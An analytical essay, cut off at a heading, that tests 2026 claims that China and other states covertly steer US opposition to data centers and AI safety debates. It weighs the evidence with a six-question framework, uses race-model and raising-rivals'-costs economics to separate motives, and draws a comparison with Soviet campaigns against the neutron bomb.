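# Foreign influence operations on AI safety and regulation debates, and how to test claims about them

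## Influence operations, and what is claimed about AI

An influence operation is an organized effort by a state, or by people working for it, to shape opinion or policy in another country, mostly by hiding who is speaking. Since the spring of 2026, American officials, investors and think tanks have said that China is running one against the American AI industry, especially against data centers, the large buildings full of computers where companies train and run AI models. Some of them say Russia and Iran are doing the same. Other people respond that Americans came to dislike data centers without foreign influence, and a few add that blaming China gives the industry a convenient explanation for its own unpopularity.

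It is hard to judge between them, partly because people use "China is behind it" to mean different things. Some mean that Beijing is pleased, and others mean that Beijing pays the protesters. Evidence that Beijing is pleased doesn't show that it pays anyone, yet people have often cited such evidence to conclude that it does.

### The vocabulary

In a clear example of an influence operation, a Chinese network that researchers call Spamouflage or Dragonbridge used fake accounts in 2022 to attack Lynas Rare Earths, an Australian mining company, over its planned processing plant in Texas. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) cites the case as a parallel to newer operations.

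"Active measures" is the older, Soviet term for political influence work abroad, including forgeries, front groups and secretly funded campaigns. In 1983, for instance, an anonymous letter that the KGB planted in an Indian newspaper blamed American military scientists for creating AIDS. A front group is an organization that claims to be independent but is secretly controlled by a state. The World Peace Council, for example, described itself as a movement of the world's peoples, but Moscow set its positions and provided most of its money.

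Open state media are outlets that a government owns or controls and that publish under their own names. In October 2025, for example, the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN released a video blaming "energy-hungry data centers" for rising American power prices. Sam Lyman's *Foreign Influence in the Campaign against American AI* (Bitcoin Policy Institute, 2026) includes the video among several such items. The operator of an inauthentic account, by contrast, pretends to be someone else. OpenAI banned a group of ChatGPT users, probably in China, who wrote posts for X in the voices of ordinary Americans worried about their electricity bills.

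Amplification means spreading messages that already exist rather than inventing new ones. According to Lyman, the Russian state outlet RT did this by promoting existing campaigns to ban data centers in Maine, New York, South Carolina and Oklahoma.

These definitions do not require the content to be false. Researchers usually call false content disinformation when the person spreading it knows it is false, and misinformation when the person shares it in good faith. They call true content spread to do harm malinformation. OpenAI found both true and false material. The accounts that wrote about data centers posted comic strips alongside links to legitimate news stories about capacity auctions, in which a grid operator pays power plants in advance to be available. Another network on X spread the claim that ChatGPT users' data had been compromised, which OpenAI calls "entirely false".

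A fact-checker could have corrected the data-breach story but would have found much less to correct in the news links. The dishonest part of the electricity posts was their claimed authorship, since people in China were writing as American householders. Checking whether a post is true therefore does not establish who wrote it, and a sound complaint about power bills remains sound when a covert operator repeats it.

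### Four debates under one name

"The AI debate" covers at least four arguments, and they attract different people. The first is about catastrophic risk, the possibility that advanced AI escapes human control or helps someone kill a very large number of people. The second is about regulation, meaning what developers must test, disclose or not build. The third is about export controls, the American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. The fourth is about data centers, and it takes place mostly in county planning meetings, where residents argue about water, noise, land and the price of electricity.

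Politicians do combine them. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont has proposed a national moratorium on new data centers and has also written that AI poses an existential risk to the human race. But the four do not all serve a single foreign interest. Some people who warn of catastrophe want tighter chip controls, which Beijing strongly opposes.

Nearly all the 2026 evidence about covert accounts concerns data centers. The posts OpenAI described were about electricity prices, tariffs and American technological dominance, and OpenAI reported none about human extinction or the control of advanced systems. Such posts therefore provide very little evidence about whether a foreign state is steering AI safety advocates.

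### The accusations of 2026

The charge went from a think tank paper to the president's social media feed in about four months.

- April 29: Sanders hosted a panel at the Capitol on the "existential threat" of AI. Two of the four speakers came from Chinese institutions, as The Washington Times (2026) reported: Xue Lan of Tsinghua University and Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance.
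- May: Interior Secretary Doug Burgum told an audience that opposition to data centers was "not organic and local" and that some of it was "foreign-sourced dark money". The remark opens Michigan Public's *The theory taking the rich by storm* (2026), an investigation by the broadcaster NPR. On May 18 the Bitcoin Policy Institute published Lyman's paper.
- June 4: Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee asked the FBI and White House advisers for a briefing on foreign campaigns against data centers. That same afternoon President Trump rejected the idea that China was behind the opposition, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump denies China is funding data center opposition movement in US* (2026). By the next day industry-friendly groups were also pressing Congress to act, as told in Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* (2026).
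- June 10: OpenAI announced its bans, and Senator Tom Cotton, the Republican who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, asked the Justice Department to investigate.
- August 27: X reported about 200 suspected Chinese accounts that were posting on AI and energy, out of 200,000 it had identified in all. The news ran the next day under the headline of Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026).
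- August 31: Trump wrote that "China could not be happier with this anti Data Center movement", a line in the Washington Examiner's *Trump says communities that don’t build data centers will be ‘backwards’*. Later that day Senator John Fetterman, a Pennsylvania Democrat, blamed China for fueling the outcry, as The Inquirer (2026) reported.
- September 14: Trump posted that there was "a SICK conspiracy going on against AI and Data Centers" and warned "Treasonists" and "Traitors" to beware.
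- September 16: The Justice Department reminded the public of the penalties for acting as an unregistered foreign agent.

Klippenstein (2026), in *Feds Think AI Critics Are Foreign Agents*, interprets the Justice Department's notice as a threat to people who protest against AI. That may be right, but Klippenstein infers it from the timing of the two September events and concedes that the department named no particular protests. The law firm Wiley, in *DOJ Reminds Public of Penalties for Unregistered Foreign Agents*, describes the notice as a general warning about two laws. The Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938 (FARA) requires people who act for a foreign principal in specified ways to register. Section 951 of the federal criminal code punishes certain agents of foreign governments who fail to notify the Attorney General before acting. Wiley also notes that the department acknowledged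 First Amendment protections.

In his post, Trump used the word "conspiracy" and then wrote that China is the only one happy about it. That sentence attributes only happiness to China, but most readers will have taken it as an accusation that China organized the conspiracy. The president had denied roughly that in June.

### Six questions

The claim that a foreign state is "behind" something in American politics can mean any of six things, and each requires different evidence.

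| Question | What it asks | A statement from 2026 that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Motive | Would the state gain if the campaign succeeded? | Trump, in the Washington Examiner: "China could not be happier" |
| Activity | Did anyone do something to influence the debate? | Fetterman, in The Inquirer: "They foment the 'anti' argument through misinformation" |
| Origin | Who ran the activity, and from where? | Taylor Budowich, founder of a pro-AI group, in Axios: a narrative "driven by foreign accounts on social media" |
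| Direction | Did a foreign state tell a person or group what to say or do? | Kevin O'Leary, a data center investor, on Michigan Public: "We found two cells inside of Utah" |
| Reach | Did people outside the operation see the messages or pass them on? | OpenAI: "no evidence of meaningful breakout" |
| Effect | Did anyone change a belief, a vote or a policy because of it? | Lyman, for the Bitcoin Policy Institute: the bill "is not the influence campaign's only scalp" |

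Trump's August remark establishes at most that Beijing has something to gain. States have an interest in many foreign disputes in which they never interfere. Fetterman claims that China is acting, but doesn't say who is doing it or whether anyone listens. O'Leary's claim is by far the most serious because it concerns named Americans. He told Fox News that a Utah nonprofit and a political consultancy were working on the Chinese government's behalf against a data center his company was planning. Both denied it. NPR checked the nonprofit's tax documents and found revenue of about $200,000 in 2024, in line with the previous decade.

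Accusers tend not to address how many people an operation reached, though posts that nobody saw cannot have persuaded anybody. The statement about reach in the table is a denial from the company that found the accounts. However, measured reach on social media does not limit an operation's total influence. A secret payment to a good local organizer could change a county's decision without showing up in a bot network's engagement figures.

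Money is hard to place among the six. If a state pays an American group, that is activity of foreign origin. It becomes direction only if the state also tells the group what to do, and many donors give to people who already agree with them. Burgum referred to "foreign-sourced dark money" without naming a state, so a gift from a Swiss foundation would make his statement true.

Headlines can also overstate a claim. "China is secretly fueling America's data center rage" asserts that China's efforts are having an effect, but the story, as Axios told it, concerned some 200 accounts and described organic opposition as "very real".

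### A directed campaign

Lyman has made the fullest case that the opposition is part of a foreign campaign. Lyman heads research at the Bitcoin Policy Institute, a nonprofit that mostly advocates for the crypto industry. Lyman was earlier a speechwriter to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and public policy director at Riot Platforms, a digital assets and AI infrastructure company, but these ties do not make the argument wrong.

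Lyman first concedes that Americans have legitimate worries about water, energy costs and the grid. Local communities should debate these, Lyman writes, but can only do so properly if they can see who is funding and influencing the campaigns. Lyman then describes three "vectors" of influence: overt Chinese and Russian state media, American nonprofits funded by the Shanghai-based businessman Neville Roy Singham, and European billionaires whose foundations give to groups now fighting data centers.

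Lyman ties the first of these to a strategy because China's messaging to Americans conflicts with its policy at home. Beijing's 2017 plan aims to make China the world's primary center of AI innovation by 2030, and the Chinese state pays up to half the energy bills of large domestic data centers. Meanwhile, its English-language outlets tell Americans that data centers are ruining them. A government that believed those warnings would be unlikely to subsidize data centers.

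Lyman presents the Sanders panel as the "culmination" of all this. Xue is a Counsellor of China's State Council, and both Xue and Zeng have appeared for years in the state outlets that criticize American data centers. At the Capitol, Xue called the AI race between the two countries "an inaccurate narrative" and argued for "safe zones" of cooperation on safety. Lyman also points to a December 8, 2025 letter in which more than 230 organizations demanded a national moratorium. Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced their bill 107 days later, and Lyman takes that speed as a sign of coordinated advocacy. Lyman stresses that the tax filings, grant lists and broadcasts are all public.

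Republicans in Congress have taken up the case with varying confidence. Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said that foreign adversaries "may be attempting" to influence decisions on data centers, which is only a reason to ask for a briefing. Jason Smith, who chairs the House Ways and Means Committee, accused American nonprofits outright of taking Chinese money and stirring up opposition. Senator Cotton wrote of a network "led by the Chinese Communist Party" and complained, in a letter his office published, that nobody in the network has faced a FARA charge.

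This position is strong on motive. It is also right about activity and origin where open state media are concerned, since CGTN publishes under its own name. The evidence on quantity is weaker. Lyman cites a video from October 2025, an article from March 2026 and some coverage in April as examples of Chinese outlets criticizing American data centers, but gives no figure for how much else those outlets published over the same period. The asymmetry also proves less than Lyman wants it to, because editors at a state newspaper can enjoy reporting a rival's electricity problems without anyone having planned a campaign.

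The case is weaker on direction. Lyman leaves it to FARA enforcement, the tax authorities and the intelligence agencies to find out whether the three streams formally coordinate, and relies instead on their "convergence on a single policy outcome". But a Swiss or British philanthropist is not a foreign state, and much of the material about Singham's network concerns chip export controls rather than a moratorium. Sanders also introduced the bill about a month before the panel met, so nothing Xue or Zeng said there can have prompted it. And 107 days is about what one would expect if a large domestic coalition wrote down its demands and a senator who already agreed turned them into a bill.

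Lyman gives no measure of reach. The word "scalp", applied to the federal bill and at least 54 local moratoriums, is a claim that the broadcasts and the grants had an effect. That claim is based on the bill and the moratoriums having come afterward.

### Amplification of a real debate

Ben Nimmo, who leads threat investigations at OpenAI, accepts that Chinese operators are at work but concludes much less from it. He told CyberScoop that the data center accounts were "jumping onto the bandwagon of a genuine and pre-existing domestic debate". On the day of publication he told reporters, "The debate existed already," according to Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate*. The article also reports an OpenAI official's comment that this seemed to be the first China-linked operation the company had seen using its models on the subject.

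The case for this view is that it explains both the presence of the accounts and the absence of any visible result. Exploiting an existing grievance with a few comic strips is faster and cheaper than creating a new one, and it is more credible because real neighbors already hold the grievance. On this view, an operator looks for arguments that are already heated and tries a few messages to see which ones get a response. OpenAI thinks the accounts matter for what they reveal about intentions, even though hardly anyone engaged with the posts. Experts who spoke to WIRED for *China Didn’t Make People Hate Data Centers* also thought any foreign interference was probably adding to tensions Americans already had.

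Nimmo answers the questions of activity and reach. On origin, he says the accounts "likely" came from China, and on effect, he reports no sign of success. He answers the question of direction only in part, and only for the operators. OpenAI believes the operators of the data center campaign worked at a private Chinese technology company with provincial-level government clients, but it could not establish which institution the tariff campaign's operators belonged to. Neither finding shows whether any American group takes orders from abroad. OpenAI was unlikely to discover that, because it has the clearest view of what people type into ChatGPT. CyberScoop pointed out that OpenAI also has an interest in the matter, because it is raising money to build data centers. That interest gives it more reason to exaggerate the threat than to play it down, so its finding of little reach is more believable.

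Others have overstated the finding when repeating it. OpenAI wrote that "PRC-origin influence operators" were testing narratives against AI infrastructure. *China-Linked Technology Companies Target U.S. AI Companies and Data Centers* (2026), a brief from the Washington think tank Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), attributes the testing to "Beijing" and says the operators work "on behalf of Beijing", though it mentions the provincial clients further down. A contractor for a provincial office may well be carrying out national policy, but that claim needs evidence.

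Rosen (2026), in *How China Is Meddling in America’s AI Debate*, writes that China has "put its thumb on" the American discussion and that Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez are giving it "unwitting assistance", but concedes near the end that the campaign "seems to have had little effect". Calling their assistance unwitting accuses them of benefiting China but rules out that they are following its instructions, since a person cannot follow instructions without knowing of them. Owen (2026), in *Is China Working Against U.S. Data Centers?*, a Heritage Foundation commentary, likewise writes that actors with links to the Chinese Communist Party "aggressively amplified" American voices, which is Nimmo's thesis in stronger wording.

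### Home-grown opposition

In *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role*, the writer Andy Masley (2026) grants that other countries have reasons to slow American data centers and that there is precedent for foreign interference. Masley also accepts that far-left groups linked to a billionaire aligned with the Chinese Communist Party have helped to block projects in one or two places, alongside a great many angry locals. But Masley objects to the size of the claim, arguing that the best-known reports, examined one by one, amount to some ineffective bot farms, some negative coverage in Chinese state media and some fringe groups, all of which matter far less than ordinary land-use politics.

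The accusers' strongest evidence is how quickly opinion changed. Masley cites polls by the climate outlet Heatmap in which registered voters were evenly split on a nearby data center in August 2025, but 71 percent were opposed in May 2026. Masley argues that such a shift could be spontaneous. Suppose a college student in 2011 had been told that a new industry was coming with large emissions, billionaire owners, and huge box-shaped buildings that each used as much power as a city and served people who lived elsewhere. Masley thinks the student would have predicted fury. On Masley's theory, a dislike of building things had been spreading since then, but it had no target until the data centers came, because American electricity use had barely grown.

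That account is plausible, but it was given after the fact by someone describing their own college friends. Better support comes from people who look for foreign campaigns professionally. Darren Linvill, who co-leads the Media Forensics Hub at Clemson University, told NPR, "We haven't found much." Linvill has observed that China's bots post little about data centers and that its state media focus far more on promoting Chinese ones. Jim Prosser, a communications consultant who formerly ran corporate communications at Twitter, told Axios that when Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, and Kathy Hochul, the Democratic governor of New York, agree on something, it is probably not a Chinese psychological operation.

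This position is mainly about effect, which Masley calls negligible, and reach. It accepts that there is a motive and some activity. It cannot rule out foreign direction. Linvill acknowledged that China might be quietly paying influencers or others, but said it would have no need to. Lack of need is a reason to think such payments unlikely, but it doesn't show that none were made. Nor do good domestic reasons for a movement prove that it had no foreign help.

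Masley and Nimmo largely agree on the facts. Both disagree with Lyman about whether the foreign activity changed anything, and the burden of proof is on whoever says it did.

### The reply from China

China's embassy in Washington told Reuters that it was not familiar with OpenAI's research but opposed "any groundless attacks or smears against China" (South China Morning Post, *Chinese propagandists stoking dissent over Trump tariffs and data centres, OpenAI says*). An embassy would say this whether or not anyone in Beijing had ordered anything, so the statement is not evidence for or against Beijing's involvement.

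A longer answer came at the end of June in *Science and Technology Daily*, a Chinese state newspaper. *Americans' Opposition to Data Centers Has Nothing to Do with China* (Gong and Hu, 2026) argues that American politicians and companies are eager to build data centers but cannot win over the public, so they use China as a scapegoat. Nearly all of the article's sources are American, including a Gallup poll, Consumer Reports and a Harvard specialist on utility regulation. It also quotes Dina Sadek of the social media analytics company Graphika, who told WIRED that the firm had not yet seen "organized or scaled" foreign operations on the subject.

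Much of that is accurate, and it overlaps with what Masley and Linvill say. But Gong and Hu are wrong that none of the allegations comes with evidence. OpenAI had published screenshots, described the operators' prompts and work reports, and explained why it placed them in China. The article would also fit on Lyman's list, since it is open state media about American data centers, written in English, that makes selective use of true complaints about electricity bills.

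## What a state gains when a rival restrains its AI

Almost everyone in this dispute agrees that China would gain something if the United States built AI more slowly. Even Masley agrees, though he thinks China has had next to no influence on American opinion. But a government may want a rival to slow down either because it hopes to overtake the rival or because it fears an accident that would hurt both countries. A model of AI races and an older idea from antitrust economics help distinguish these motives and show why outsiders can rarely tell which one a government has.

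### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins, so precautions make a team less likely to win. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

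Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for "enmity". A team with e = 0 doesn't care which team succeeds, and one with e = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team trims its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it, so the benefit is εse/µ. On the other hand, the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has just made its own AI more dangerous, at a cost of ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the benefit equals the cost, which happens at

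s = µ/(en)

if µ is smaller than en. If µ is larger, every team chooses complete safety. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

With two teams, full enmity and µ = 1, the chance of disaster is 50 percent. Halving the enmity reduces that chance to zero. With five teams at full enmity and the same µ, it is 80 percent. The race is also safer when µ is high, because skill then decides the outcome and teams gain little by skimping on precautions.

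Armstrong and colleagues found, to their surprise, that more information can increase the danger. At these values, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 percent if each of the two teams learns its own capability, and it is also 67 percent if both teams' capabilities are public. A team that knows it is weak takes risks to compensate, and a leader that can see a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead.

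The model describes development teams that don't try to influence each other, but it also shows what a state gains when its rival becomes more careful. The rival wins fewer races and causes fewer disasters in the races it does win. At e = 1, a state gains nothing from a rival's safe AI, so it wants the rival to be careful only because care slows the rival down. At e = 0, the state cares only about preventing disasters, but it would make the same public request for its rival to be careful.

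*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) makes a similar point about much harsher measures. A state might sabotage a rival's AI project because it fears either the rival's strategic advantage or the creation of a system that pursues goals nobody intended.

### Raising rivals' costs

The economic idea comes from Salop and Scheffman's *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983), which pointed out that a firm can gain by raising its competitors' costs. The firm gains at once, even if the competitors stay in business, and it may spend very little. A mandatory product standard, for example, can shut out rivals while costing almost nothing to a firm that already meets it. Antitrust lawyers had long worried about predatory pricing, in which a large firm sells at a loss until its competitors go under, but that is expensive and the reward is uncertain.

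The strategy is profitable if it raises the price the firm can charge for its existing output by more than it raises the firm's own average cost. If customers are very sensitive to price, the price will rise little, and the firm will gain little from hampering its rivals.

An American moratorium on data centers would do China almost no direct harm, so Beijing would welcome it even if the benefit were small. But China would gain much less if American companies put the same computers in Canada or the Persian Gulf than if they never built them.

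Wong and Fedasiuk (2026) make a similar argument about Chinese diplomacy in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*. Since 2023, China has proposed a series of international initiatives on AI governance. Wong and Fedasiuk expect the spread of Chinese standards to lower barriers for Chinese exporters while "increasing costs, friction, and political dilemmas for American AI firms". China pursues these aims openly at the United Nations and elsewhere, which shows that a state with this motive has legitimate ways to act on it.

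### An illustrative example

The following numbers are illustrative, not estimates. Two states, A and B, are racing. Winning is worth 100, losing is worth 0, and a catastrophe is worth −200 to each state. The risk of catastrophe is 10 percent. If there is no catastrophe, A has a 40 percent chance of winning and B has a 60 percent chance. A's expected payoff is therefore 0.9 × 0.4 × 100 − 0.1 × 200 = 16, and B's is 34.

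| Situation | A's chance of winning | Risk of catastrophe | A expects | B expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both race | 40% | 10% | 16 | 34 |
| B slows, risk falls a little | 60% | 7% | 41.8 | 23.2 |
| B slows, risk falls a lot | 60% | 2% | 54.8 | 35.2 |
| Both slow | 40% | 2% | 35.2 | 54.8 |

When B slows and the risk falls only to 7 percent, A gains 25.8 points and B loses 10.8. Most of A's gain comes from its better odds of winning, since A would expect 34 if B slowed but the risk stayed at 10 percent. B breaks even if the risk falls to 2.5 percent and gains slightly if it falls to 2 percent.

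A does well in every row where B slows. So if A's diplomats warn B that AI is dangerous, their government may want to overtake B, fear a catastrophe, or both. Similarly, a citizen of B who believes that slowing down would cut the risk to 2 percent has a patriotic reason to demand it, and might support the same bill as a paid agent of A. Whether the 7 percent or the 2 percent case holds depends on a fact about AI, which can't be discovered by asking who benefits.

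Theorists disagree about whether slowing down unilaterally makes sense. B's restraint reduces the danger only if A does not take the same risks in B's place. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which a catastrophe hurts everyone equally, whoever causes it. This shared harm cancels out when each player compares its options, so a higher risk does not deter anyone from racing. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) treats the race as a trust dilemma, in which both states would prefer mutual restraint but each would rather race if the other does. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two profit-seeking firms and finds that the leader can benefit from pausing on its own when it gets too far ahead of what is safe, while the follower keeps racing.

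These results depend on their assumptions, and none of them establishes which game the United States and China are in. But they show that someone can recommend American restraint, even unilateral restraint, based on American interests alone.

### What the Chinese state wants from AI

China's plans leave little doubt that it wants more AI quickly. In 2025, with the 2017 plan already in place, Xi Jinping urged the government to mobilize national resources to speed up AI use across the economy (Wang 2026, *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate*). The State Council's "AI+" initiative aims for adoption of new smart devices and AI agents to exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030.

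Those targets appear in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (SCSP, 2026), a newsletter from the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy group. It argues that Americans debate safety against speed, while the Chinese state mostly weighs speed against control. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on six kinds of AI risk. Chen began with political security and warned that hostile forces could use synthetic video and automated accounts to wage "public-opinion warfare" inside China. Chen proposed stronger Party leadership, tighter management of information and more domestic technology, but did not propose slowing development.

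The Chinese state also limits what its citizens may say about AI. Wang reports that censors have removed articles calling for access to foreign AI tools and articles warning that AI would lower the quality of creative work. Complaints about scams and lost jobs can still appear. The limited public criticism in China is therefore poor evidence that the public is content, and Chinese outlets that lament American electricity bills do not have a free debate on the subject at home.

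Some Chinese concern about catastrophe is nonetheless real. China has begun to discuss catastrophic risks more concretely while investing heavily in AI, and a Chinese counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes launched in February 2025 (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). China's internet regulator now lists loss of control among the risks in its governance framework, according to SCSP, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory has drawn up "red lines" for dangerous capabilities. SCSP judges that the people who work on such risks have far less authority than the security and industrial ministries.

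So both motives in the example exist within the Chinese government, and the stronger ministries back the competitive one. When Xi visited Washington in late September 2026, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on advanced AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents, but neither agreed to slow its AI development.

### Safety talk as containment

On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, published an essay arguing that the leading companies must improve their models more slowly. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed it. Chinese state media attacked it almost at once, which would be surprising if Beijing mainly wanted Americans to worry about AI and slow down.

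The *Global Times*, a state-backed tabloid, called the essay a "Cold War playbook" whose real purpose was to curb Chinese AI (*China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI*, The Straits Times, 2026). A Foreign Ministry spokesperson used the term "fear-mongering" in response to Amodei's warnings about a Chinese lead. Two days later, the tabloid published *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), in which several Chinese experts argue that the companies calling for a slowdown and the politicians refusing one share the aim of containing China. Ma Jihua, a telecom industry analyst, says in the article that a leader who finds it hard to stay ahead will "want everyone else to slow down". The Russian state outlet Sputnik repeated the article's thesis the following week in *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026).

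Other Chinese writers make an argument very close to raising rivals' costs. Liu Dian of Fudan University told Global Times (*How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown*, 2026) that the leading companies could easily afford audits and safety tests but later entrants would struggle to, so these measures would slow competitors more than the leaders. The American investor David Sacks, a former White House AI official, made much the same complaint on behalf of startups.

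The most developed version of this argument is by Li Yuhua, in Huxiu's *美国AI巨头集体呼吁放慢前沿模型能力 背后是资本、安全与竞争的三重博弈* (2026). Li compares the proposed slowdown to the Hongmen banquet, a feast in Chinese history that was a trap for the guest, because China would have to join or be blamed for refusing to keep the world safe. If China joined, Li expects that model tests, monitoring of computing power and outside verification would follow American industry standards, which would limit how fast China could catch up.

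The suspicion has some basis. In his essay, Amodei also urged Washington to keep advanced chips and chipmaking machines out of China (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). He wrote that democracies should slow down only as much as they could without losing their lead, according to a Reuters account cited in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen Qingrui, 2026). Anthropic has separately written of the chance to "lock in a 12-24 month lead" over China.

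Lyman infers that Beijing is acting in bad faith, and that its talk of electricity bills must be a campaign, because China would gain if America fell behind. The same reasoning leads to the conclusion that Anthropic's talk of safety must be a cover, because Anthropic would gain if China fell behind. But Amodei may well believe both that AI is dangerous and that a Chinese lead would make it more dangerous. In the race model, these beliefs correspond to a high s and a fairly high e, which are compatible.

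The attacks are also imperfect evidence of Beijing's own preferences. Chinese outlets rejected a slowdown combined with chip controls and limits on China, and they might have responded much more favorably to an unconditional American slowdown. A government could also criticize a policy in public and encourage it in secret. Still, anyone who thinks Beijing is behind American calls for a slowdown has to explain why its newspapers tried to discredit the most prominent one.

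### Reasons to stay out of it

Even a state that badly wants its rival to slow down has reasons not to campaign for it covertly, including the damage that exposure does to the cause. The data center accounts that OpenAI banned had hardly any audience, but the announcement gave supporters of data centers a new argument, and local opponents can now expect to hear that China is behind them. If Beijing wanted more moratoriums, posts with so little reach were not worth that damage. Exposure is less of a deterrent if the aim is simply to make Americans quarrel, or if the operators are contractors who get paid whether or not the cause succeeds. The Soviet Union campaigned against Western nuclear weapons for decades despite the risk of exposure.

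Another reason is that a state urged to restrain its AI can respond that its rival should do so first, or at least do the same. In the example, A expects 54.8 if B alone slows and the risk falls to 2 percent, but only 35.2 if both slow. If A helped convince B that AI is dangerous, B would have a strong argument for inspecting A's laboratories. Something similar has already happened. Amodei's essay proposed that the United States and other countries try to bring China under similar limits, and Lian Jye Su of the research group Omdia told The News International, for *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026), that China is "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies.

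The demand for reciprocity affects some AI debates much more than others. An Ohio family that opposes a data center because of higher power bills does not ask China to stop building data centers. Someone who fears that AI will escape human control has good reason to ask for that, because an escaped Chinese system would be just as dangerous. Beijing can therefore benefit from local opposition to American data centers without being asked to restrain its own AI, while arguments about extinction call for restraint from China too.

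### The opposite motive

A foreign state may also want a rival to have fewer rules. China's clearest interest in American AI policy is the removal of the export controls on chips. Lyman's paper for the Bitcoin Policy Institute is mostly about efforts to slow American AI, but it also documents years of articles against such controls. The Tricontinental Institute, a think tank funded by Singham, published its first such article in November 2021, about a year before the United States imposed chip controls relevant to AI. Some Chinese coverage of data centers also reads at least as much like a case for freer trade as a case against the centers. In April 2026, the *Global Times* blamed their "difficult birth" on America's "unilateralist policies" and dependence on Chinese electrical equipment.

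People who worry about catastrophic risk are usually the ones suspected of serving a rival's interests, but many of them favor strict chip controls, while companies that want to sell chips to China do not. Nearly 200 Silicon Valley companies publicly opposed possible American restrictions on Chinese open models, which anyone can download and adapt, according to the Chinese state-run *Global Times*. Their position helps China, but it also saves them money, so the overlap doesn't show that they take instructions from Beijing.

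Before the talks with Xi in September, Trump wrote of AI that "I want to leave it exactly where it is", and added that this was China's position too. By the standard many people apply to opponents of data centers, he had adopted a Chinese talking point.

### How much motive can prove

China published its goal of leading the world in AI in 2017, eight years before most Americans had an opinion about data centers. It would have the same interest in American delays whether its agencies had commissioned thousands of posts or none, so that interest is very weak evidence either way. Because the interest has lasted since 2017, it also cannot by itself explain why opinion moved so quickly between 2025 and 2026.

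China's motive makes an operation more plausible and gives investigators some idea of where to look. If Beijing chose its causes carefully, it would prefer those that slow America and require nothing of China, such as local opposition to data centers and opposition to chip controls. The accounts OpenAI found wrote about electricity bills and tariffs, which is roughly what one would expect.

The same reasoning makes some accusations harder to believe. An American group that campaigns for tighter chip controls and an AI treaty with inspections inside China wants things Beijing has publicly resisted. Anyone who says China directs such a group can't rest the claim on motive, because China has more reason to oppose the group's campaign than to support it.

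## Soviet campaigns against Western nuclear weapons

The Soviet Union stood to gain from weaker Western nuclear forces, and from 1977 until the late 1980s it campaigned against one new American nuclear weapon after another. Millions of people in the West opposed the same weapons for their own reasons. This is the closest historical parallel to the claims about data centers, and it is much better documented because NATO has released some of its secret files, East German and Soviet archives opened after 1990, and a few intelligence officers defected or wrote memoirs.

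One of the released files is NATO's *Communist Involvement in Current Campaigns Against the Political and Military Capability* (1982). A committee of allied security officials wrote it to inform their own governments, not to persuade the public. They disliked the peace movement's aims, so their concessions in its favor are more believable than their allegations against it. They seldom give sources for either.

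### The neutron bomb

A neutron bomb is a small nuclear weapon that kills mainly by radiation and produces less blast and heat than an ordinary one. American planners wanted it for use against Soviet tank forces in Europe. The Washington Post revealed the plans in June 1977.

Moscow reacted within two months. The news agency TASS attacked the neutron bomb on July 30. A few days later a Soviet weekly printed an article whose title, "Stop the Neutron Bomb", became the slogan of the Western campaign. The article's writer belonged to the International Department, the Soviet Communist Party office that supervised political work abroad. The World Peace Council then declared a week of action, and on August 8 the communist parties of 28 countries called on socialists, social democrats and Christians to join them.

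The Dutch Communist Party refused to sign that statement. Its leader had ended a 14-year break with Moscow only that year and did not want the party to do Moscow's bidding again. But the party soon changed leaders and ran the most successful campaign in Europe. It set up an "Initiative Group" that its own members dominated, and included some well-known outsiders to make the group look respectable. More than 300 local groups followed, and a petition collected over 1.2 million signatures. In March 1978 the party brought more than 150 foreign delegates to Amsterdam, and about 50,000 people marched there the next day. According to NATO's committee, the party kept in close contact with the Soviet and East German embassies throughout and met officials as senior as Mikhail Suslov, a member of the Politburo.

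If the committee's account is right, the Initiative Group was therefore a front group. The committee's claim that Soviet machinery had "demonstrably initiated" the whole campaign is more doubtful. The leak in Washington came first, and *Do all paths lead to Moscow?* (Nehring and Ziemann, 2012) traces the West German protests to a polemic by Egon Bahr, a leading Social Democrat. Bahr was responding to the news from America and argued that ethics mattered more than solidarity within the alliance. In the Netherlands, a council of churches started its own campaign against nuclear weapons at almost the same time as the communists, and local activists worked on both campaigns.

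President Carter decided in 1978 not to produce the neutron bomb, which was the outcome Moscow wanted. The NATO committee said that the campaign lost momentum after his decision, but did not claim that the petitions had changed his mind. President Reagan reversed the decision in 1981.

### The intermediate-range missiles

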